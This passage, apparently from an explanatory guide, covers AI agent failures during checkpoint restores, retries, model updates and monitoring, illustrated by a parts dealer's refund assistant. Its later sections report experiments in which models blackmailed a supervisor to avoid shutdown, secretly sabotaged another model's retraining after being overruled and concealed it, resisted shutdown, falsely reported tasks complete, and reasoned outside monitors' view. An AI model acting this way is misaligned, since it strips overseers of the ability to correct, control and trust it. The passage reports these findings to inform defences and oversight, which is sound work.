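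Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs that they restored from a checkpoint, and in none of 10 runs without a restore. The test shows that restoring causes the duplicates, but not how often a real agent would produce them, because the checkpoint always came just before the payment. With so few trials, the true rate even in this setup could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). They also collected user reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks. They found problems with repeated or leftover effects in all of them, and no framework that guaranteed an action would happen exactly once.

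Telling the model to reuse its key is not a dependable fix. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI models a timed-out request, the valid key and a spare key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the spare was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. An operator who changes the model or rewords a tool's description would have to test key reuse again.

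### What each kind of checkpoint restores

No checkpoint could have restored Bob's 500 dollars, because the bank is outside the agent's recovery boundary (the set of things a rollback restores). Wu and colleagues compare recovery boundaries of three widths.

| Checkpoint | Examples | What it restores | What it leaves as it is |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | Messages, intermediate results, finished and pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
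| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files and some or all of the conversation | Running programs, files outside the project, outside services |
| Whole machine | E2B | Files, working memory and running programs | Outside services, and anything the framework stores elsewhere |

Systems with the same boundary still differ in when they save, what they save and what they restore. By default, CrewAI saves only after each finished task, while LangGraph saves after each step. A CrewAI agent that crashes on the tenth action of a task may therefore have to repeat the first nine. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves a project's files before changing them, but it skips files larger than 10 megabytes and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. When a user goes back several versions, Hermes restores the old files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user choose between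 restoring the files, the conversation or both. E2B runs agents on isolated cloud machines and copies the whole machine whenever the developer's program requests it.

Research on undoing an agent's work is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Those 27 cover three different abilities: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The last, which is what the bank's customer needs, is the rarest. The survey is not exhaustive, so the share is approximate.

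### Five failures after a faithful restore

An agent may go wrong even if the software exactly restores an undamaged checkpoint. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this happens, each of which could occur at the parts dealer.

*Missing state* means the checkpoint didn't include something the agent needs. Suppose the assistant corrects a price list and writes a note that the list has been checked. After a crash, the framework restores the note but reloads the price list from its original template. The assistant then relies on the note and sends customers the uncorrected list. The fault in Claude Code that discarded earlier reasoning from idle sessions similarly left the agent to continue without information it needed.

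In an *inconsistent state*, all the parts are present but come from different moments. For example, an employee might restore the files from 10:00 but keep the conversation from 11:00. If the assistant fixed and tested a form letter at 10:30, the conversation still records a passed test, but the letter contains the old mistake.

The *outside world may have changed* since the checkpoint. Suppose an assistant saves a list of the employees who receive the sales report on Monday. One of them leaves the company on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a restored copy of the assistant sends that person the report. Wu and colleagues express this with a function Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the assumptions in a saved state s still hold in the outside world W. Its value can change from 1 to 0 between saving and restoring s, even though s stays the same. Vague words in an agent's notes create many such dependencies.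 The researchers counted 1,357 references whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, and the most common was "now", which appeared 222 times. If an agent is restored on a later day, a note to ship a parcel "today" refers to the wrong day, so the agent should save the date.

An agent can also make *different choices on replay*. Suppose the assistant checks a random sample of 20 catalogue pages before printing and finds a wrong price, but crashes before recording it. After the restore, it checks another random 20 pages, finds nothing wrong and approves the catalogue. Both checks were reasonable, but the assistant approved the catalogue because the first result was lost in the crash.

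Bob's second payment is an example of an *unrecorded effect*. These effects can also leave behind something that nobody manages. If the assistant creates a new access key and crashes before recording it, the restored assistant creates another. The first key stays active, and an employee isolating the assistant for maintenance might not know to revoke it.

### How often the failures occurred

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions. They took 241 tasks from TerminalBench, which covers command-line work such as programming and system configuration. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved operating systems, databases and a simulated household. In each execution, the researchers restored a random checkpoint with the framework's own function and, where necessary, repeated the later steps. They repeated those steps three times when looking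 for different choices. They counted a failure only if it affected something that could change the outcome of the task.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Missing state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Different choices on replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
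| Unrecorded effects | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The overall figure for inconsistent state is misleading on its own because the failure occurred in about 70% of executions in the two systems that save project files and never in the others. Copying the whole machine prevented both missing and inconsistent state, but half of the E2B executions still took a different path on replay. The products save at different times, so the table isn't a ranking. E2B has no automatic save schedule, so the researchers chose to save after every tool call.

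All the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-v4. The rates of missing and inconsistent state depend mostly on what a framework saves, so they would probably be similar with another model on the same tasks. The rate of different choices could change much more, because some models are more consistent than others. The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects is weak evidence about agents that handle money, because few of these tasks used an outside service. An assistant that pays refunds all day would produce such effects after almost every checkpoint.

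These rates also measure hazards, not damage, since an agent that takes another path after a restore may still finish the job correctly. Detection errors are a smaller concern, because the researchers inspected every execution by hand and found that 98.7% of the failures their automatic method reported were real.

To study effects outside the agent, Wu and colleagues built a separate test of 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created and changed resources. They tested whether an agent could avoid errors by changing the order in which it acts and records the action. An agent that acts first may repeat the action if it crashes before recording it, while one that records first may skip the action if it crashes before taking it. When the researchers caused a failure between the two steps in every workflow, recording after acting went wrong in 90 cases and recording before acting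 in 93.

Such high rates are unsurprising given where the researchers placed the failure. If a ten-minute task includes one payment, and the payment is recorded 50 milliseconds after it is made, a crash at a random moment has a 1 in 12,000 chance of falling in that gap. But crashes are not always random. In Bob's case, the payment led directly to the garbled receipt that caused the crash. Recording the payment before making it would only replace the risk of paying twice with the risk of not paying at all.

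### Harm after ordinary programming errors

An agent can repeat a payment without crashing or restoring anything. Many agents act by writing short programs. If a program fails on its third request, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again, which can repeat them. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies this in recorded runs from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, mail and payment services. The failures arose naturally in the agents' own code.

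The researchers replayed 200 sampled cases from ten models. They could confirm that a program had stopped partway in 145 of them and judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of the 143, the agent then did something harmful that it never repaired. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Nearly all the confirmed cases involved shopping, so the rate may differ for other work. Some of the harm may also have come from bad planning and would have happened without the interruption.

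Duplications accounted for 20 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In four others the agent destroyed something, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had already filled. In the remaining six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. An automatic rule that looked for repeated requests caught 75% of the duplications in the whole sample but only 41% of all the harm. The dealer would therefore also have to compare the final state with what the customer asked for.

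Trofimov and Novikov also tried adding idempotency keys, in a pilot with 17 cases and a small model, gpt-oss-20b. Without keys, six recoveries were harmful. Five were harmful when the software enforced keys that the model supplied, and seven when it also blocked requests without a key. These differences are too small to mean anything, but the runs show that the keys didn't help because the model made up a new key for an action it had already taken.

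Software could instead calculate the key from the contents of the request. The researchers checked this against the recordings and found that it would have recognised every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart after emptying it. The dealer would have the same problem with a customer who returns two identical pumps and is owed two identical refunds.

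### When checking first is not enough

An agent can check whether an action has already happened before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that does this automatically and reports that it makes agents more reliable. But a check made too soon after the action may not detect it.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and six simulated services. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always discovered that the action had gone through, and they duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in transit, the same models checked, found nothing and sent it again, which produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

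Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. A request that has vanished and one that will arrive late look identical until the late one takes effect. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must therefore sometimes duplicate a late one. Waiting helps only if the service has a known time limit. If a request can take at most Δ to go through and the service's records lag behind by λ, the agent has to wait for

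Δ + λ

before it looks. With two minutes for processing and three for the records, that means five minutes for each unclear payment. Few services publish such a limit.

Keys worked much better in these tests than in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot. When every action that changed something could carry a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and when software attached the keys automatically, 99% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once. The difference probably arose because Li's agents usually had to repeat one request whose key was still in their conversation, while the pilot's agents rewrote whole programs, and because many of the pilot's errors were not repetitions. An agent restored to a point before it created the key no longer has it, so the key has to be stored outside the checkpoint.

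The dealer also can't find duplicates by asking the assistant. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, Li's agents reported completing the task.

### Five frameworks with different rules

Frameworks can repeat work even when no model rewrites anything. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them with plain programs in place of language models and kept a separate record of every effect. Khan judged them against a "resume contract" with six requirements:

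- Work continues from the last recorded state.
- Each effect happens at most once, unless the user deliberately starts a new branch.
- If the user tries two answers from the same checkpoint, each answer gets its own result.
- The framework refuses to save invalid data.
- One approval counts once.
- Two recoveries from identical records make the same decisions.

Khan adds that an interrupted run must eventually finish, since a framework that never resumed anything would otherwise pass.

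| Framework | Finished work on resuming | Other behaviour |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Kept after a pause for approval, repeated after a crash | Ignored a second, different answer; saved invalid data silently |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated, although the manual for its checkpoints promises otherwise | Its own records hid the repetition |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Kept with one method; partly repeated with another, as its manual warns | Gave each answer its own result |
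| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Not repeated | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated | Rejected altered data with an error |

A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another may get different behaviour without any warning. CrewAI's behaviour is the hardest to notice. It rebuilt its data from the beginning, so a counter ended on the correct number even though a finished step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, and the framework's records would still have looked right.

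Suppose a clerk approves a refund that an agent proposes, then returns to the same checkpoint and rejects it to see what the agent would do. In such cases, LangGraph stored the rejection but acted on the approval again. The fault recurred in all 80 runs with two Claude models. Part of the difficulty is that the same message can be an accidental repeat or a deliberate request for a new branch. Khan proves that no framework can handle both correctly unless the message carries a mark that distinguishes them.

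One approval could also trigger the same action several times. If several processes received the clerk's answer at about the same moment, for example because a network delivered it repeatedly, each could carry out the approved action. With 16 processes, the action happened 16 times in each of the ten repetitions, on both databases that Khan tried. A copy of the answer that arrived after LangGraph had finished did no harm. The approval could be reused for roughly as long as the approved step took, so a slow model or payment service would increase the risk.

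Khan also built and tested a repair, called REMIT, which requires a process to claim the approval in a shared database before acting. Only one claim can succeed. When two processes competed, the action happened exactly once in each of ten repetitions on each database. An earlier design checked the claim while saving the answer, and it stopped the losing process only after that process had acted. The working version is optional because LangGraph uses the same function to inspect and resume a paused run, so inspecting a run could use up its approval unless the developer marks the request as an inspection.

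An operator could also switch to an engine designed for interrupted work. DBOS, which records the result of each step in a database and reuses it after a crash, passed every test that Khan ran on it. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, which is probably acceptable if a clerk has taken several minutes to approve. These tests cover particular versions and show that the faults exist, but they don't measure how often users encounter them.

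### Which remedies researchers have tested

Zheng and colleagues propose a design, also called ACRFence, that would tolerate the model's tendency to rewrite requests. It would keep a log outside the agent of every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If only details such as the reference number had changed, the system would return the old result without acting again. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch. The researchers have not built the system, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes.

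*Agent libOS* describes a working system with a stricter rule. The system saves the intended action before contacting a service, then classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. It never treats a timeout as proof that nothing happened. After a crash, it does not repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, and it can flag the task for a person. The system passed all 33 tasks in the paper's own evaluation. However, it can't reverse effects outside the system either.

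| Remedy | Evidence so far |
| :- | :- |
| Software attaches keys that the service honours | Tested by Li on simulated services |
| Processes claim each approval in a shared database | Tested by Khan on LangGraph |
| An engine reuses the recorded result of each step | Tested by Khan on one small workflow |
| The service remembers which approvals it has accepted | Tested by Zheng and colleagues in a few simulated cases |
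| A log marks unclear outcomes as unknown | Built and evaluated in *Agent libOS* |
| A second model compares new requests with the log | Proposed by Zheng and colleagues, not built |
| Agents save exact dates and names in place of "now" or "here" | Recommended by Wu and colleagues, not tested |

A restored agent may still hold a single-use approval with no record of having used it, so it matters whether the service keeps its own record. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every repeat. A time limit would give further protection against old checkpoints, though the researchers didn't test one.

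### A resume procedure for the dealer

The dealer has to prepare the first three steps before anything goes wrong.

1. **Keep a log of effects outside the checkpoint.** Before each refund, the harness writes down the return number, amount, customer and key. Afterwards it adds the outcome. Restoring the assistant must never restore an older copy of this log.
2. **Let software create the keys.** A key such as "return 1042, refund 1" stays the same however the assistant words its request, and it distinguishes two identical pumps if each has its own return number. The payment company has to honour the key.
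3. **Make approvals expire at the service that accepts them.** Each approval covers one refund of a stated amount, works once and lapses after, say, an hour.
4. **After a crash, allow only one process to resume.** Staff hold the queue and turn off automatic restarts until they have finished the remaining checks.
5. **Check the restore point.** As *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out, a consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. The latest checkpoint may therefore be the wrong one. Files and conversation should come from the same moment.
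6. **Compare the checkpoint with the log.** The harness marks finished actions as done before the assistant can act, and blocks their keys in case it tries anyway.
7. **Look up permissions and facts again.** The assistant gets today's spending limit, not the saved one, and fetches prices, addresses and stock levels afresh.
8. **Settle every unknown outcome.** The harness asks the payment company about the key, or sends the same request with the same key. If neither is possible, a person decides.

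Suppose the assistant crashes at 14:03 and its last checkpoint dates from 13:50, when refunds 1041, 1042 and 1043 were all waiting. The log shows that the assistant has since paid 1041 and sent the request for 1042 without receiving a reply, but has not started 1043. If it restarted from the checkpoint alone, it could pay the first two again. With the log, the harness skips 1041 and asks the payment company about 1042. The harness lets the assistant pay 1043 after confirming that the refund is still due and the approval is still valid.

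If the payment company deletes keys after 24 hours, the same steps could pay 1042 twice after a long weekend, even with the original key. The harness should therefore store the time limit with each key and stop resending when it runs out. An employee then has to look for the refund in the payment company's transaction list. If it isn't there but might still be in progress, the employee should wait or call the company before paying, because the dealer can more easily pay the customer a day late than recover a second refund.

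## Testing and monitoring the transition itself

A parts dealer that uses an AI assistant can't know whether its procedure for resuming interrupted work is effective until someone interrupts the assistant on purpose and checks what it does next. Most evaluations leave this out and test only one fixed version, freshly started, with every tool and safeguard working. Well-known benchmarks of tool use include databases and long conversations, but as Wang (2026) notes in *Callability Is Not Operability*, they mainly measure how well an agent performs within a given tool environment.

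Evaluators have good reason to hold conditions fixed, because a crash halfway through a test makes two models' scores hard to compare. But if they discard the interrupted run and repeat it, they lose any evidence it contained about interruptions.

Let t be the share of requests that arrive during transitions, h_S the rate of harmful outcomes in steady state and h_T the rate during transitions. The overall rate is

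h = (1 − t) × h_S + t × h_T

Most evaluations estimate only h_S, the harm rate during normal operation. Suppose 1% of requests arrive during transitions, and the harm rate is one in 10,000 normally and one in 100 during transitions. The overall rate is about two in 10,000, twice the evaluation's estimate.

### A test table for the dealer

The rows below are transitions, and the columns are faults that a tester can cause on purpose. Each cell gives the condition for passing.

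| | Safeguard late | Versions mixed | Tool call interrupted | Permission withdrawn while paused |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Startup | No customer gets an answer before the filter works | The service stays closed until its parts match a tested combination | A test refund appears once in the payment company's records | The assistant starts without the permission |
| Hot-swap | The old version keeps all traffic until the new one's filter works | Each return gets one refund, whichever version handles it | The new version does not repeat the old one's call | Neither version can use the permission |
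| Rollback | The old model gets no traffic until the current filter works with it | The old version reads the new one's notes correctly or rejects them | The old version does not repeat the new one's call | Restoring the old settings does not restore the permission |
| Resume | The queue stays closed until the filter and log work | The assistant converts a session from another version or passes it to a person | The harness settles the unknown outcome before any retry | The assistant stops and reports the task as blocked |

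To run the test in the last cell, a tester lets the assistant propose a refund on a test order, pauses the task, revokes the assistant's refund permission at the payment company and resumes the task. The assistant passes if the company's records show no refund and the task appears on the list of blocked work. It fails if it responds to the rejection by sending the customer a voucher of the same value.

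Every cell needs two control runs. In one, the tester leaves out the fault and confirms that the refund goes through. In the other, the tester switches off the protection and confirms that the test reports a failure. Wang calibrated the measurements similarly, using cases known to be good and bad, because a detector that never fires would also report no violations.

Because the timing of an interruption matters, the tester should cut the connection at three points in the call: before the request leaves, after the payment but before the reply, and after the reply but before the log entry. That makes 12 tests in the third column and 24 in the whole table. Running each test five times, at five minutes a run, takes ten hours, most of it unattended.

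Five runs are enough to find gross faults, but even if all five are clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The dealer needs about 60 clean runs to show that the rate is below 5%, which is worth doing for the cells that involve payments.

### Experiments with interruptions and lost state

Wang has run experiments of this kind. Each matched pair used the same task, starting data, failure and model, and differed only in whether the interface between the agent and its tools had a particular protection. The test software caused the failures at fixed points, and Wang judged the outcome from the stored data instead of the agent's final message. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

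| Failure | Protection | Effect of the protection | Pairs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A brief interruption | A way to continue the same call | Recovery rose by 100 percentage points | 72 |
| The program loses its working state | A copy of the state kept outside the program | Recovery rose by 100 points | 72 |
| An action succeeds but the reply is lost | Tools that recognise a repeated action | Duplicates fell by 56.9 points | 72 |
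| Data or permissions change before the action | A check at the moment of acting | Unsafe actions fell by 50.0 points | 72 |
| The tool reports the wrong result | A check of what actually happened | False claims about the outcome fell by 27.8 points | 144 |

The two 100-point results are not very surprising, because Wang caused the failure that each protection handles and then removed the protection. They still show that none of the three models could make up for the missing state by reasoning. A lost reply creates the same uncertainty as the late requests in Li's tests, so the tool has to either report whether the action happened or make repeating it harmless.

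Wang counted a safe stop as a correct result when the task called for one. A benchmark that rewards only finished tasks would penalise an agent for declining to use a permission it had lost, and a developer who trained on that benchmark would be teaching the agent to use the permission anyway.

Checking results reduced false claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously. A dealer who used GPT-5.6 Sol without this check might see no problem until an update replaced the model with a less cautious one.

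The experiments don't show how often these failures happen in real use, because Wang caused them deliberately. Most of the services were also simulated. In a smaller repeat with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones produced none.

### Agents that rely on outdated files

An agent's information can go out of date even if nothing crashes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings and sees that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent still says the customer must pay for shipping, because the old number remains in its conversation.

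The researchers built 40 tasks from a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They changed a fact in the files, let the agent read it, and restored the original as soon as the false version had entered the conversation. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored files. They compared four responses to the change:

| Response to the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
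| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A message that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of the conversation | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files stayed the same, so the errors came from changes to the files. The repair software, Concord, replaces outdated text in the conversation if the edit is small. Otherwise, it removes the text and makes the agent reread the file. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the required comparison, and also fewer than making no repair.

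After the simple message that "some prices may have changed", GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread a file, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. Sending this message to a resumed assistant is therefore a poor substitute for loading the new prices.

A perfect score on 40 tasks is still consistent with a failure rate of about 7%, and these were short question-answering tasks with local files. The prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool. It also does not correct a plan or summary that the agent has already based on the old text, so a resumed agent could still have a wrong plan even when its files are accurate.

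### Checking the monitor after the model changes

Many operators rely on monitors to catch what their tests miss. The monitor is often a language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can work out what a system is doing, and whether it is behaving as it should, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

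A monitor's test results apply only to the model it was tested on. A new model may write down less of its reasoning, or describe the same action in words that the monitor scores differently. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better initial training and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

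AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend in tests of new models before release. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitors useful. The trend across models cannot be used to predict what a particular update will do.

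The operator therefore has to test the old monitor on the new model. Suppose the dealer's monitor caught 45 of 50 staged violations by the old assistant, such as refunds above the limit to a test customer. The tester has the new assistant produce 50 violations of its own, because replaying the old transcripts would only test the monitor on the old model. If the monitor catches 30, it clearly works less well on the new assistant. If it catches 42, the difference could easily be chance, and the tester needs more cases. The tester should also count false alarms on ordinary work. A model that breaks a rule on instruction may behave differently from one that does so unprompted, so a good result is only partly reassuring.

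monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. One update could therefore change both the agent and its monitor, and the two might share a blind spot.

A monitor also has to be running. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own estimate, made afterwards, that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach had it been running. Staging a harmless violation at the start of every run would show whether the monitor is on.

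Safety arguments, like monitor tests, can stop being valid when the model changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. Developers have to establish that reason again for every more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws partly on experience with earlier models, and lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

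### What models do when told they will be replaced

An agent that reads company email may learn that it is about to be shut down. In 2025 Anthropic simulated this with a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 read that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes some versions of the test in which the model could discover that another agent with different goals would replace it.

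Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers and found blackmail rates as high as 96%, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Direct orders not to cause harm often failed to prevent it. In a statement at the time, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

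Newer Claude models do much better on this test. The Next Web (2026) reports that every one since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers now know the test well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on cases like the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas generalized better.

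*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation that put agents in charge of a transition. In it, 12 models each played a research agent at an AI company that was about to alter another model by further training. The agent had objected and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. Most models sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team, in up to 13 of 20 runs.

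In one of the cases where the agent concealed a change, it reported a normal run and admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved inputs. A program could compare the inputs with the approved ones before and after the run, without relying on the agent's honesty.

The main objection to all these tests is that the scenarios are contrived. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for situations that produced failures, so their failure rates are not a basis for ranking the models or predicting behaviour in ordinary work. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. But models in the 2025 experiments blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that they were only playing along with a test, although written reasoning is not a reliable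 guide to why a model acts.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that evidence from shutdown experiments is too narrow to support claims about existential catastrophe. It examines a study in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when the instruction explained how to comply. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them.

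Thorstad's criticism is persuasive about catastrophe, but the dealer faces the smaller question of whether an agent with access to email and settings could disrupt its own replacement. The simulations show that this is possible, but not how likely it is. The dealer can test for this by giving the old and new assistants the same tasks, with and without a notice that they will be replaced on Friday, and comparing what they do.

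The precautions take little effort. Staff can state clearly what the agent should do and why, and give it somewhere to raise objections. In one experiment with ten models, a reporting channel under outside control cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%. Most importantly, staff can revoke the agent's credentials at the services that accept them, which works whether or not the model cooperates. Thorstad warns that designing models to accept shutdown can make them perform worse, an effect known as a "safety tax", which revoking a key avoids.

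### Oversight rules for periods of change

An operator should avoid changing a model and its safeguards in the same step. If the dealer replaces both at once and the number of blocked refunds halves, the new assistant may be proposing fewer bad refunds, or the new filter may be missing more of them. It is safer to add the new filter while the old one stays on, then replace the model, and remove the old filter last, and each step needs its own test.

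This takes longer and blocks more legitimate work for a while. If each filter independently blocks 1% of requests by mistake, the two together block about 2%. The rule also has exceptions. For example, a probe built for the new model gives no valid scores on the old one, so engineers have to introduce the probe and the new model together, after testing the pair without live traffic.

Hold points like those in a plant's startup plan are also useful for AI systems. AISI used one after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation acted against real people. It paused its riskiest evaluations and committed to tightening control of internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing its test design before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most evaluation work, about eight weeks after it reported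 the incident.

One drawback of a pause like this is that nobody learns what those evaluations would have found in the meantime. If its conditions are vague, the pause can also drag on until impatient staff work around it. Each condition therefore needs a test, a person responsible for it and a review date.

The dealer can also restrict a new assistant's permissions until it has passed its checks. Suppose the dealer lowers the limit for refunds without approval from 50 to 20 euros after an update, and 30 refunds a day fall between the two limits. A clerk who takes two minutes per refund spends an hour a day reviewing them. If the clerk agrees with 150 proposals in a row, which takes five days, the assistant's error rate on such refunds is probably below 2%. The assistant may behave differently once it can pay without approval, so the dealer should treat raising the limit back to 50 euros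 as another change and monitor it.

Someone with no stake in the launch should have the authority to stop it. So far, companies have done more to give outsiders access than to give them control. METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its results. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. An evaluator with these rights can correct a company's account of the risk but would need further authority to halt an update in progress.

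An outsider with the power to stop a transition may misread a harmless signal, and every mistaken stop delays improvements and repairs. A stop in the middle of a hot-swap could also leave two incompatible versions running. The operator should therefore agree beforehand on what "stop" means at each stage, such as sending all new requests to the old version. The company could be allowed to restart after answering the objection in writing.

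An incident report should record the operating state as well as the model's name. It should give the version of each layer, the time since the last change, the active permissions and the safeguards that were working. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) includes some of this. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models off. These details show that 9 in 43 is not a failure rate for a public model with those safeguards on.

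The recorded state has to come from a live check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude reached real systems during tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A record copied from the intended settings would have repeated the error. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some from runs with internet access. It later scanned 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a second look, and found no further cases as serious. The first search would have been much easier if a connection test had been run and logged each time.

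Detailed reports can help attackers by showing when a safeguard tends to be off, so operators may need to give regulators the full version and publish less detail. Operators should also report how many hours their systems spend in each state, because those figures are needed to calculate whether an hour of updating is more dangerous than an hour of normal service.
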